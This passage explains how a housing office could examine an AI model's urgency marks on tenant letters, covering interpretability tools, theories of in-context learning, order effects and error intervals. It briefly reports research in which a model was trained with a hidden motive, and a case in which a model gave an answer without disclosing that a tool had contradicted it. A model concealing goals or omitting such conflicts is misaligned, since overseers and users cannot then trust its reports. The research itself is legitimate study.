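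NLAs have a clearer advantage when the relevant fact isn't in the text. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. It then had an automated investigator look for the motive. Using NLAs but without access to the model's training data, the investigator succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% when it used other tools. If the housing office suspected that its model had a hidden aim, an NLA might be worth trying. In the tenant's case, though, the likely causes are the words of the new letter and the 40 old ones, which the office already has.

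### What a tenant can get from this today

The office first needs access to the model's activations. If it pays a provider to run the model, it normally receives only text, and only the provider can inspect the activations. If it runs a model on its own computers, it can record the activations, but it still needs a tool made for that model to interpret them. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used ready-made NLAs for four freely downloadable models and found that they also worked on lightly retrained versions, with a noticeable loss only for the largest model. All four models are much weaker than the best current ones. An office that switched to one of them could inspect its model more easily but might give more wrong marks.

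Making a new NLA takes a lot of computation. For Gemma-3-27B, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. Using an NLA is also slow, because it writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes. If the old letters average 200 words, the prompt has roughly 10,000 tokens, and describing each token's activation at a single layer would take about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider anything longer than this impractical. Bazzani and Mossing reduce the computation by averaging activations over a stretch of text before describing them. Averaging suits information spread over a whole passage, but it dilutes anything present at only one position.

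Even a resource-intensive analysis covers only part of the model's computation. A standard NLA reads one layer, and the choice of layer can determine what it finds. In the hidden-motive investigation, NLAs trained on a later layer missed the motive, although they mentioned some of the habits. With a variance explained of 0.7, the unexplained 30% could contain the reason that determined the mark, so 0.7 isn't the share of the reasons for an answer that the description includes.

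Somebody also has to turn the output into a sentence the tenant can use. The outputs in this table are invented.

| Tool | Output for the damp letter | Work left for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | "Feature 20417, strength 8.3" | Read the passages where the feature is strong, name it, and test whether it affected the mark |
| Attribution graph | Hundreds of features joined by arrows | Group the features, follow the main routes, and put them into words |
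| Activation oracle | "The problem is minor." | Choose the question, reword it to see whether the answer changes, and test the answer |
| NLA | Several snippets of prose for each position, some of them false | Choose the positions, remove false details, look for repeated themes, and test them |

The NLA's output is the riskiest to pass on because it looks the most finished. A language model writes this output too, and training rewards it for reconstruction, not accuracy. Researchers know to ignore the white jacket and look for repeated themes, but a tenant who received "The model sees this as a minor cosmetic issue" would have no reason to doubt it, and might take it as a more direct view of the model's reasoning than anything the model itself wrote.

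So the office should treat the output of these tools the same way as the reasons the model gives, and tell the tenant only what reruns have confirmed. The tools may also add little as a source of reasons to test. Karvonen and colleagues asked older Claude models to guess the causes of four puzzling behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had investigated with NLAs. The models were given only a description of the behaviour, and their first three guesses included the cause found with the NLA at least 60% of the time.

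### The case for expecting more

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues hope that NLAs will lead to general models that translate between activations and language. Such a model might be used to identify which earlier words shaped an activation, or to predict how an intervention would change the output, without anyone running the experiment. An office could then explain a mark in minutes, using evidence about the run that produced it.

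One argument for this view is that only internal evidence can distinguish two processes that give the same answers, as in the addition example. Another is that an unprompted description can reveal something nobody thought to ask about. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before any obvious cue, which led the team to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. Karvonen and colleagues showed that the cause could be guessed, but the descriptions gave the team both the idea and evidence for it.

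Internal evidence may also be harder to fake. A model can leave an influence out of its written reasoning, but training rewards the verbalizer for conveying as much of the activation as it can. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this training may make the verbalizer honest even when the model it describes is dishonest. Other methods have also sometimes confirmed what an NLA suggested. In one test, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator. An attribution graph then showed that a feature for "ends in 91" outweighed one for "ends in 92".

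Bazzani and Mossing made their NLA's descriptions substantially more accurate by giving it activations from many layers instead of one and adding a short final stage of training in which a judge model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they applied the same rewards throughout training, the descriptions became vague, because vague claims are seldom false. Long training on reconstruction also made the descriptions worse at revealing some kinds of information, including how the model had solved a mathematical problem. None of their changes made the NLA better at recognising when a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt.

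If that is right, better descriptions won't be enough, because the tenant needs to know what the model would have done with a different prompt. Denamganaï's classifier gives some reason for hope, since it detected traces of a hint's effect that the descriptions left out. We don't yet know whether future tools can put such traces into words, but the prediction test that Karvonen and colleagues used is a good way to find out. A tool would be worth an office's money if it helped people predict, better than they could from the letters alone, which edits would change the mark.

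## Why errors in learning from a prompt are hard to trace

Suppose a surveyor finds that the damp marked "not urgent" is dangerous, and the tenant asks what went wrong. When ordinary software makes a mistake, a programmer can often find the faulty line. Here the model worked out its own rule from 40 letters, and researchers disagree about how models do this. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2024) reports that one team likened in-context learning to a general-purpose learning algorithm, while another argued that models don't even learn how inputs relate to labels from the examples in a prompt.

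### Four accounts of in-context learning

Each layer of a transformer runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. *When Context Sticks* (Rød, Streit and colleagues, 2026) reviews four accounts of what models do with demonstrations.

The simplest way a model learns from a prompt is by copying. Olsson and colleagues identified "induction heads", which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. If the prompt contains "No hot water: urgent" and ends with "No hot water:", an induction head makes "urgent" more probable. Researchers have located such heads inside models, but copying explains little about how a model handles a letter that resembles none of the 40.

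Todd and colleagues found that a small number of attention heads carry a compact summary of the task, which they call a function vector. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* (Chung, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes how to find one. Researchers shuffle the labels of the demonstrations, which usually makes the answers worse, then replace one head's activation with its average from correctly labelled prompts. If the right answer becomes more probable, that head matters for the task. The function vector is the sum of the averages for all the heads that matter. Adding it to a model's activations can make the model more likely to do the task, even when the prompt contains no demonstrations. Yin and Steinhardt found that larger models depend mainly on these heads when they learn from a few demonstrations. Induction heads may be an earlier stage that models go through in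 training.

According to the Bayesian account, which Xie and colleagues proposed, a model learns in training which tasks are common, and then treats the demonstrations as evidence about which task it faces:

p(answer | letter, demonstrations) ≈ Σ p(answer | letter, task) × p(task | demonstrations)

In the Bayesian account, the sum runs over every task to which the model assigns some probability. Wang et al. (2025), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, support this account with their finding that models tend to apply whichever function from training gives a low error in the prompt. But Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, found that small transformers can do better than the account allows. Each of their tasks was a direction in ten-dimensional space, and training included only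 directions within a set angle of a fixed one. An ideal Bayesian learner would assign zero probability to any direction outside that range. Yet once the range reached about 120 degrees, the models did well on every direction, including almost the exact opposite of the fixed one.

The remaining account is based on gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that adjusts a model's weights in training. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that a single attention layer can perform one such step on the demonstrations, changing the activations instead of the weights. When they trained transformers in the usual way, the models arrived at the same weights the researchers had constructed by hand. Dai and colleagues argue that GPT-type language models do something similar, though the evidence is stronger for small models on numerical tasks.

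These accounts are more compatible than they seem, because induction heads and function vectors are parts of a model, while Bayesian inference and gradient descent describe what the parts calculate. Chung and colleagues connect the two levels by treating a function vector as a stand-in for the model's belief about the task. Fitting a straight line with a penalty on large weights gives the same predictions as Bayesian inference with a bell-shaped prior, so experiments on line-fitting tasks may not distinguish the two. In every account except plain copying, the model's rule comes from its training and several demonstrations together.

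It is less clear how much the labels matter. Min and colleagues replaced correct labels in demonstrations with random ones and often saw only a modest drop in accuracy, so demonstrations may work partly by showing the model the possible answers and the format. Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues found in *Memorization in In-Context Learning* (2024) that demonstrations also bring out text the model memorised in training, and that they produced most of this effect even without their labels. An old letter could therefore affect the mark by bringing out a memorised passage about housing that isn't in the prompt.

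### Two rules for "urgent"

The Bayesian account is incomplete, but it's the easiest to calculate with. Suppose the model considers two meanings of "urgent". Under rule A, a problem is urgent if it endangers health. Under rule B, it is urgent if the water or power has failed. Before the model reads the old letters, each rule has a probability of 50%.

Most of the old letters can't help, because 37 of them would get the same mark under both rules. A squeaky hinge is not urgent under either, and a newborn in a flat without water is urgent under both. Only three letters separate the rules:

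- Staff marked mould in a child's bedroom "urgent", which fits rule A.
- They marked rat droppings in a kitchen "not urgent", which fits rule B.
- They marked a dead light circuit in an empty storeroom "urgent", which also fits rule B.

If staff apply their own rule correctly 90% of the time, the probability of these three marks is

under rule A: 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009

under rule B: 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081

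The odds are 9 to 1 for rule B. Dangerous damp is urgent under rule A but not under rule B, so the model should assign a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 to staff marking the new letter "not urgent". If staff had marked the rat droppings "urgent", the odds would be 9 to 1 for rule A, so changing one of the 40 old marks would have reversed the model's mark for the new letter.

Other changes would have done the same or left the mark close to a coin toss:

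| Change | Odds afterwards | Probability of "not urgent" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 to 1 for B | 82% |
| Relabel either letter that favours B | 9 to 1 for A | 18% |
| Delete either letter that favours B | Even | 50% |
| Add two letters that favour A | 9 to 1 for A | 18% |
| Start with 95% for A instead of 50% | 19 to 9 for A | 36% |
| Assume staff are right only 60% of the time | 3 to 2 for B | 52% |

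If the office's policy is rule A, both letters that favour B have the wrong mark. These could be chance mistakes, though at 90% accuracy, two or more mistakes among three letters happen only about 3% of the time. Or the staff may have followed rule B for years, and the model correctly learned their habit instead of the policy. The prompt would look identical in both cases.

We can do this calculation only because the example has two rules, both written down. A real model may give some weight to many rules that nobody has listed.

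Doubt about the task should fall quickly as evidence accumulates. In the example, each further letter that favours B multiplies the odds by nine. In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, Wakayama and Suzuki (2026) prove more generally that doubt about the type of task shrinks exponentially with the number of demonstrations. They assume that the new task comes from the same mixture of tasks as the training data, which nobody can check for one office's idea of urgency.

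### A bound on the error

*Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, a review by Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), sets out a mathematical limit on the error, based on the same picture of hidden tasks:

error ≤ P + L × φ + (e^(2Kφ) × c × ε)^m × Δ

Here the error is the difference between the probability the model gives an answer and that answer's true probability under the task that the new letter most strongly suggests.

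P, the pretraining term, is the largest gap between the model's probabilities and those of the process that produced its training text. L × φ is the dependence term, where L is the length of the answer in tokens and φ is an upper bound on how much earlier demonstrations still affect each token once the task is known.

The rest is the task-ambiguity term. Δ is the probability, judged from the new letter alone, that the task is not the one it most suggests. The number of demonstrations is m, the length of the training sequences is K, and c corrects for tasks that start out unequally probable. The ambiguity of the demonstrations themselves enters through ε:

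ε = 1 / (1 − Δ) × the largest value of Δᵢ / (1 − Δᵢ)

Δᵢ is the ambiguity that remains after reading only demonstration i and its label. If Δ is 0.4, the most ambiguous demonstration has a Δᵢ of 0.2, φ is 0 and c is 1, then ε is about 0.42. Three demonstrations reduce the task-ambiguity term from 0.4 to about 0.03, and ten make it negligible. The other two terms remain no matter how many demonstrations the office adds.

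This works only if the quantity in brackets is below 1. In the two-rule example, each of the 37 letters that fit both rules leaves the odds even, so Δ and the largest Δᵢ are both 0.5 and ε is 2. For 40 letters, the term comes to 2⁴⁰ × 0.5, or about 550 billion. An error in a probability can't exceed 1, so the bound is useless to the office. Its assumptions also fail, because they require every demonstration to point to the same task, and the three informative letters don't all do so. The bound also doesn't measure whether the answer matches what the office meant. If the new letter most suggests a rule that the office doesn't use, the mark could be wrong even with an error of zero.

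An outsider can observe very little of this:

| Quantity | What an outsider can find out |
|---|---|
| m and L | Both, by counting demonstrations and tokens |
| K | Only if the developer publishes it |
| P | Nothing, since even the developer doesn't know the true probabilities behind the training text |
| φ | Nothing directly. Deleting old letters shows how the model's probabilities move, but this mixes dependence with lost evidence about the task |
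| Δ, Δᵢ and c | Only guesses, based on an assumed list of tasks and their starting odds |

The office can still count wrong marks, but a count doesn't show how much each term contributed.

Other theories divide the error differently but have the same difficulty. Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, separate picking the wrong task from generalising badly. They show that training data with many extreme, unusual tasks helps a model pick the right task in unfamiliar conditions, but makes it generalise worse when training data is limited. So even a developer who attributed one error to the training data could make the other kind more common by changing that data. Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Quantifying How Pre-Training and Context Benefit In-Context Learning*, relate performance to the length of the prompt and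 the distance between the training tasks and the new one, but the office knows only the length.

### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

If nobody can trace an error to its source, it might still help to know what kind of doubt lay behind the answer. Data uncertainty, or aleatoric uncertainty, comes from noise or ambiguity in the material. Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, is the part that more evidence or a better model could remove. Chung and colleagues define both with entropy, which measures how evenly probability is spread over the possible answers:

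entropy of the answer = model uncertainty + average entropy of the answer once the task is known

The average on the right is the data uncertainty. In the two-rule example, probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18 have an entropy of 0.68 bits. If the rule were known, the probabilities would be 0.9 and 0.1, with an entropy of 0.47 bits. The data uncertainty is therefore 0.47 bits, and the model uncertainty is the remaining 0.21 bits, which more letters could remove. Only more careful staff could reduce the data uncertainty.

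This calculation needs a list of tasks that nobody has for a real model. Chung and colleagues use a function vector instead. They build it from the activations of the prompt they are studying, add it back into the model, and treat the entropy of the resulting answer as data uncertainty. They then subtract that from the total uncertainty to get model uncertainty.

Testing such a method properly would require prompts for which the right split is already known, and Chung and colleagues found no benchmark that tests the split directly. Earlier researchers had mostly tested their methods on related tasks, such as detecting made-up answers, which a method might do well without separating the two kinds of uncertainty. Chung and colleagues therefore propose their own test. They expect only data uncertainty to rise when they put wrong labels into the demonstrations or mix in questions that have two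 right answers, and only model uncertainty to rise when they rephrase the new question and insert stray characters. In their toy experiments, larger models came close to this pattern, but in smaller ones both kinds of uncertainty changed together.

In *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, Qchohi and Rossi (2026) trained a small transformer on arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, then replaced some of the answers in the prompts' demonstrations with random numbers. Both model uncertainty and data uncertainty rose, although they note that one might expect mainly model uncertainty to rise, because the random answers make the task harder to infer.

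The two-rule example suggests why wrong labels are a poor way to test data uncertainty alone. If all three informative letters had favoured B, the odds would have been 729 to 1 and model uncertainty about 0.003 bits. A single wrong label cuts the odds to 9 to 1 and raises model uncertainty to 0.21 bits, while data uncertainty stays at 0.47 bits because the assumed accuracy of the staff hasn't changed. A model that also estimated how careless the staff were would show a rise in both. A method that separates the two correctly could therefore fail a test that requires only data uncertainty to rise. Until researchers settle this, the office shouldn't tell the tenant that the model went wrong "because the old letters were ambiguous".

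### Which demonstrations, and in what order

Multiplying the probabilities for the three letters gives the same result in any order. Wakayama and Suzuki show that an ideal Bayesian predictor ignores the order of demonstrations when they are drawn independently from the same task. Their proof covers a simplified transformer that can't respond to order because it averages over its demonstrations, but real models do respond to order.

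In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared how much accuracy depends on the order of demonstrations and on the choice of demonstrations. For each task they drew up ten sets of 8 to 28 demonstrations, put each set in ten different orders, and tested each of the 100 resulting prompts on 500 questions. Accuracy varied with an average standard deviation of 1.97 percentage points when they reordered a set, and 2.25 points, only about 14% more, when they replaced the set but kept the same order. The 15 models were mostly small, with up to 27 billion weights. For GPT-5 nano, the only GPT-5 model they tested, order mattered slightly more than choice.

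Many individual answers can change even when overall accuracy varies by only two points. If a model marks 90% of letters correctly with each of two orders of the old letters, its marks could still differ on as many as 20% of the letters it is judging. For a tenant whose letter was one of those, the mark depended on the order in which an employee happened to paste the old letters.

The office could look for a good order for the examples in its prompt. Li and colleagues tried 128 orders on a separate set of labelled examples, and the order that scored highest came within about 1% of the best possible accuracy on classification tasks. Around 250 labelled examples were enough to find it. But an order that worked best on one collection of maths problems did no better than a random order on another.

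Order can matter far more when a model has to combine many items into one answer. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave 15 models lists of 2,000 short items and asked which of two labels applied to most of them, for example whether more reviews were positive or negative. The true split was always 1,100 to 900. They used only items that two of the models had labelled correctly one at a time, and arranged each list in seven orders. Every model's accuracy differed by at least 40 percentage points between its best and worst orders, and for some the difference was about 90. Models generally did best when the majority items came first, and over half did worst when those items were in the middle.

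Some of that gap is chance. Most orders were tested on only 30 prompts per model, and comparing the best of seven with the worst exaggerates the difference. If order had no effect, a model that was right about three-quarters of the time would still show a gap of roughly 20 points. Two models failed to give a valid answer about 90% of the time, so their figures rest on very few runs. But chance can't explain why the same arrangement helped so many models.

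The written reasoning suggests that one cause is a failure to process the whole list. Chen and colleagues read 222 traces that ended in a wrong answer, and 72% of them mainly mentioned items from the start of the list, usually stopping within the first 200. Prompts that stressed the need to process every item did not consistently improve results for the three models they tried. The housing office's task is different, because the model marks one new letter instead of counting old ones. But the result would apply almost directly if the office asked the model whether most of this month's letters were urgent.

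Earlier material can also interfere with later material. Rød and colleagues trained small transformers to predict numbers from two kinds of formula, linear and quadratic. They showed each model up to 20 linear examples followed by up to 20 quadratic ones, and asked for a quadratic prediction. The error generally grew with the number of linear examples. Extra quadratic examples reduced it, but each one helped less than the one before.

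How well a model recovered depended on its training. Models trained on linear formulas first and quadratic ones afterwards recovered fastest, while those trained on both in random order recovered least. Two models given the same misleading prompt could therefore make errors of very different sizes. Rød and colleagues warn against treating their numbers as predictions about large language models. Still, if the office changed its policy on damp last spring and its 40 letters run from oldest to newest, its prompt has much the same structure.

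### What more demonstrations do and do not fix

In the largest of these experiments, *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) collected 1.89 million predictions from each of four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral and Phi-3.5. The nine tasks used artificial symbols as far as possible, so that the models would have to learn from the prompt instead of relying on what they had learned in training. One task was to decide whether a string of letters contained "abcabb". Others were to check a route through a maze or work out the balance in a vending machine. The prompts contained 0 to 100 demonstrations. De Wynter deliberately gave 5% of the items wrong labels, so a model that had learned a task could score at most 95%.

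Average accuracy rose with more demonstrations and peaked at 50 to 100. When the models had to judge whether a few moves would connect two parts of a route through a maze, without instructions in the prompt, average accuracy rose from 9% with two demonstrations to 77% with 100. Part of that rise came from learning the format, because de Wynter counted answers in the wrong format as mistakes. The differences between models and between prompt styles narrowed as demonstrations were added. Shuffling the demonstrations had little effect.

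This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, who used at most 28 demonstrations. The two studies suggest that order matters less when there are more labelled demonstrations. Chen and colleagues found strong order effects with 100 to 2,000 items, but their items had no labels and the model had to use all of them.

De Wynter made five test sets for each task that differed increasingly from the demonstrations, for instance by using larger mazes. Accuracy fell as the difference grew, even with many demonstrations. The fall was more than three times as steep when the prompt had the model write out its steps as when it contained only demonstrations. Accuracy on one task also did little to predict accuracy on a similar one. The best average accuracy was 94% for finding "abcabb" but 63% for checking whether a route solved a maze, although a very simple kind of machine can do both.

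So if the housing office gives the model 100 old letters from one summer, the model may learn to mark summer letters well but be unreliable in November, when the letters are about damp and broken heating.

### Why a wrong mark rarely has one source

To name the source of an error, the office would need to find something wrong that, if corrected, would have made the mark right. It would also have to rule out anything else that meets the same test. In the two-rule example, if the office means rule A, the marks on the rat droppings and the storeroom both meet the test. Correcting either would have been enough, so the office has no reason to name one as the source rather than the other.

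Several other conditions also had to hold: only three of the 40 letters the employee chose carried any information, nobody defined "urgent" in the prompt, and training left the model without a strong preference for rule A. Of all the causes, only the mislabelled letters look like errors. In a real model, the order of the letters and the model's assumptions about careless staff also contribute, and the office has no way to look up those assumptions.

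The office can name the source of some errors. For example, it can blame a missing page if the full letter gets the right mark. When it can't name a source, it can report which corrections would have changed the mark: "The mark on your letter was wrong. Two old letters in the program's instructions also had wrong marks, and correcting either one changes yours to 'urgent'." This explanation is true and useful to the tenant, and the office can give it without claiming that everything else worked as it should.

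### Why ordinary statistical guarantees don't carry over

Statisticians can often promise that a rule will work on new cases without knowing the source of each mistake. In a textbook case, somebody draws n examples at random from a population and picks the best of H candidate rules. With 95% confidence, the rule's error rate in the whole population exceeds its error rate on the examples by no more than

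√( ln(H / 0.05) / 2n )

With 40 examples and 1,000 candidate rules, this comes to 35 percentage points. That is a weak guarantee, and the housing office can't give even that.

The task has no fixed training set, which makes errors harder to trace. The employee chose the 40 letters by hand, and the model also draws on a vast body of text that nobody collected for this office. Neither is a random sample of the office's letters, and the model had no list of H rules to choose from.

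A Bayesian guarantee wouldn't need a list of equally eligible rules, but it would need the prior, which is the probability the model gives each task before it reads the demonstrations. Nobody outside the developer can work out this prior, and the developer probably can't either. Azizian and Hasan's limit on generalisation error shrinks with the square root of the number of training tasks, so four times as many tasks would halve it. But the text developers train on isn't divided into tasks that anyone could count.

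Each new prompt is also in effect a new predictor, because replacing the five example letters, reordering them or rewording the instruction changes the rule for turning letters into marks. A guarantee for last month's prompt therefore doesn't automatically cover this month's. The office can, however, keep one prompt, one model version and one set of settings fixed, and count mistakes on fresh letters.

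De Wynter argues that in-context learning fits the mathematical definition of learning but falls short of it in practice. His definition requires a learner to keep its error low even when new cases come from a different source than the examples. This is stricter than the usual definition, which assumes both come from the same source, so models that fail it may still learn something from a prompt. But their failure means an office can't assume its results will hold when the letters change.

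### Stronger models and longer prompts

The problem may be shrinking. Models are getting better, prompts can now hold thousands of letters, and theory predicts that doubt about the task disappears as evidence accumulates. De Wynter's results partly support this, since order and wording mattered less with many demonstrations. Chung and colleagues also found that the two kinds of uncertainty were easier to separate in larger models.

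The evidence on whether stronger models are less sensitive to order is mixed. Li and colleagues found that the effect of order fell from 2.23 points in the smallest Qwen2.5 model they tested to 1.19 in the largest, but rose from 1.84 to 2.77 among the Llama 3 models. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average accuracy, 82%, but still had a gap of 40 points between orders. De Wynter tested no reasoning models, but he expects them to do better on his tasks and still be sensitive to changes in the data.

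A longer prompt reduces errors caused by independent mistakes but can entrench those caused by shared habits. Suppose the office pastes in 400 letters, 30 of which separate the two rules. If the office means rule A and staff make independent mistakes 10% of the time, about 27 of the 30 will favour A, and the model will almost certainly pick the right rule. But if the staff habitually treat damp and vermin as minor, 20 of the 30 might favour B. The odds for B, the wrong rule, are then 9¹⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1, far higher than they were with 40 letters. Chen and colleagues also found that the gap between orders tended to widen as their lists grew longer, so length can also add errors.

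A longer prompt makes a shared mistake easier to discover, because two marks that contradict the office's own policy could easily be an accident, but 20 could not.

Writing the definition into the prompt ("Urgent means a danger to health") can correct the error, but its effect depends on how many letters the prompt contains. If this sentence multiplies the odds for rule A by 100, it outweighs the 9 to 1 odds for B from the original 40 letters and corrects the mark. With 400 letters, the odds for B are 3.5 billion to 1, and the definition makes no practical difference. De Wynter similarly derives that if an instruction counts no more than any single demonstration, its share of the influence vanishes as demonstrations are added. He also found that instructions made of random words worked almost as well as real ones once the prompt contained many demonstrations. Newer models may well give written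 instructions more weight than the ones he tested. The office can test this by adding the definition and rerunning letters whose correct mark it already knows. It should also remove from the prompt any old letters that contradict the definition.

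## Measuring an error rate for a task set in the prompt

An office can measure how often the marks are wrong even if it can't tell what caused a wrong mark. Most of the work is choosing the test letters and establishing the correct mark for each.

### The procedure

1. Fix what is being tested. Record the exact model version, the settings, and the whole prompt, including the order of the 40 old letters.
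2. Choose the reference class, the set of past cases that will supply the rate. For the tenant, this could be every letter that reached the repairs inbox in the last three months.
3. Draw letters at random from that class. Leave out any that are in the prompt or that helped somebody choose it.
4. Establish the right marks. Two repairs officers apply the office's written definition of "urgent" separately, without seeing the model's mark or the original one. A surveyor visits if they disagree.
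5. Run each letter exactly as the office does in practice, and count each kind of mistake.
6. Report each rate with an interval.
7. Repeat the test with other orders and other selections of old letters.
8. State when the figure expires.

Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population. This assumption lets a tester generalize from the questions already asked to the next one. For most published tests the population is hypothetical, but the housing office can draw a random sample from a real one, its inbox.

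A test that used only letters that led to an inspection would leave out the problems that staff underrate, because staff mostly sent inspectors to problems they considered urgent. The advantage of using those letters is that the office already knows how bad each problem was.

The settings matter because temperature controls how often the model picks a less probable token. Testers sometimes set it to zero to remove random variation, but Evan Miller advises against this. In one of his examples, a model's probability of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across questions. At normal temperature, the model is wrong a third of the time. At zero, it always picks the more probable answer and is wrong a quarter of the time. An office that tested at zero but sorted its letters at normal temperature would report the wrong rate.

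Running each of 200 letters five times still gives a sample of 200 letters, not 1,000. Evan Miller averages the runs for each question and treats the average as one result. If the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, running each one twice instead of once reduces the variance of the estimate by a third. More runs can't reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from which questions happened to be in the sample.

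### Four error rates from one test

Suppose the office tests the model on 200 letters, of which 40 are urgent. The model misses 10 of the urgent letters and wrongly flags 4 of the other 160.

| | Model's mark: "urgent" | Model's mark: "not urgent" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really urgent | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Really not urgent | 4 | 156 | 160 |
| Total | 34 | 166 | 200 |

These counts give four different error rates:

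| Question | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often is a mark wrong? | 14 of 200 | 7% | 4.2% to 11.4% |
| How often is a "not urgent" mark wrong? | 10 of 166 | 6% | 3.3% to 10.7% |
| How often is an "urgent" mark wrong? | 4 of 34 | 12% | 4.7% to 26.6% |
| How often does the model miss an urgent letter? | 10 of 40 | 25% | 14% to 40% |

The tenant knows that the model marked their letter "not urgent" and wants to know how likely that mark is to be wrong, which is 6%. The 25% is the chance that the model misses a letter that is urgent. A manager deciding whether to use the model needs that figure, but a tenant who heard it without an explanation might well think there was a one in four chance that their own letter was urgent.

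The overall error rate is the least useful of the four, although it's the one people usually quote. If only 2% of letters were urgent, and the model still missed 25% of those and wrongly flagged 2.5% of the others, its overall error rate would be about 3%. Labeling every letter "not urgent" would give a lower overall error rate, 2%, but would miss every urgent letter.

The 6% also depends on the office having drawn its letters at random. Urgent letters are rare, so an employee might test 100 urgent letters and 100 others, which would measure the miss rate more precisely. But if the model performed as before, it would miss 25 urgent letters and correctly mark about 97 of the others "not urgent", so about 20% of its "not urgent" marks would be wrong. The office would have to reweight the results to match the share of urgent letters in its real inbox before giving the tenant a figure.

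Even a properly measured 6% applies only when the office knows nothing about the tenant except the mark. Suppose a surveyor has seen the wall and thinks there is an 80% chance that the damp is urgent, which is odds of 4 to 1. The model marks 25% of urgent letters and 97.5% of the others as "not urgent", so that mark multiplies the odds by 0.25/0.975, or about 0.26, which makes them roughly even. The chance that the mark is wrong for this tenant is therefore about 50%, not 6%, assuming that the model is no better or worse at letters like theirs.

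### Calculating the interval

The intervals in the table are Wilson intervals, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here p is the observed error rate, n is the number of letters it comes from, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For the 10 wrong marks out of 166, p is 0.0602 and the formula gives

(0.0718 ± 0.0380) / 1.0231 = 0.033 to 0.107

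If the office repeated the whole test many times with fresh letters, about 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true rate.

Most textbooks teach a simpler interval, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), which relies on the central limit theorem. Evan Miller recommends it for tests with many questions. It works badly for small tests because it uses the observed error rate to estimate how much that rate varies. If the model makes no mistakes on 20 letters, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which would mean that the model never errs. Wilson's method includes every true error rate that could plausibly have produced the observed count, so it gives an interval from 0% to 16% for the same result.

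Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured the difference on simulated tests for which they had set the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the textbook's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals did well even on small tests, as did a simple Bayesian method that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely. They recommend either one. For the office's 14 mistakes in 200 letters, the textbook interval runs from 3.5% to 10.5%, while Wilson's runs from 4.2% to 11.4%. The difference is small, but the textbook interval is lower at both ends, which makes the model look slightly better.

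All these formulas assume that the letters are independent. If a pipe bursts and nine tenants write about it, the model will probably get all nine letters right or all nine wrong, so they give little more information than one letter. Evan Miller found that allowing for such grouping tripled the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) on DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. If the office's 200 letters came in pairs that always had the same result, they would count as only 100 letters, and the interval around 7% would widen to between 3.4% and 13.7%. Bowyer and colleagues found that Miller's correction for grouping also gives intervals that are too narrow when data are scarce. The office can avoid the problem by drawing no more than one letter about each incident.

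### Sampling error and variation across prompts

A Wilson interval covers only sampling error, which comes from which letters the office happened to draw. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, separates this kind of variation, between questions, from variation between runs of the same question and variation caused by the prompt or the scoring method. Selecting or ordering the demonstrations differently can change a model's answers, as the previous section described. To measure that effect, the office can make ten prompts, each with a fresh random selection of 40 old letters in random order, and run the same 200 test letters through all of them.

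Drawing more test letters shrinks sampling error but not variation across prompts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) shows in simulations that the usual intervals therefore become more misleading as a test grows, because they close in on the result for one prompt while the differences between prompts stay as large as ever. If the two kinds of variation are independent, a rough formula for the standard error is

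standard error = √( p(1 − p)/n + τ²/k )

where τ is the standard deviation of the true error rate from one prompt to another and k is the number of prompts tested. Suppose τ is 2 percentage points.

| Test | Runs | Letters to label | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt, 200 letters | 200 | 200 | 2.7 points |
| 1 prompt, 2,000 letters | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2.1 points |
| 10 prompts, 200 letters | 2,000 | 200 | 2.0 points |

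The calculation uses the 83% of letters that the model marked "not urgent". The last two tests need the same number of runs and are about equally precise, but one requires officers to establish the right marks for another 1,800 letters.

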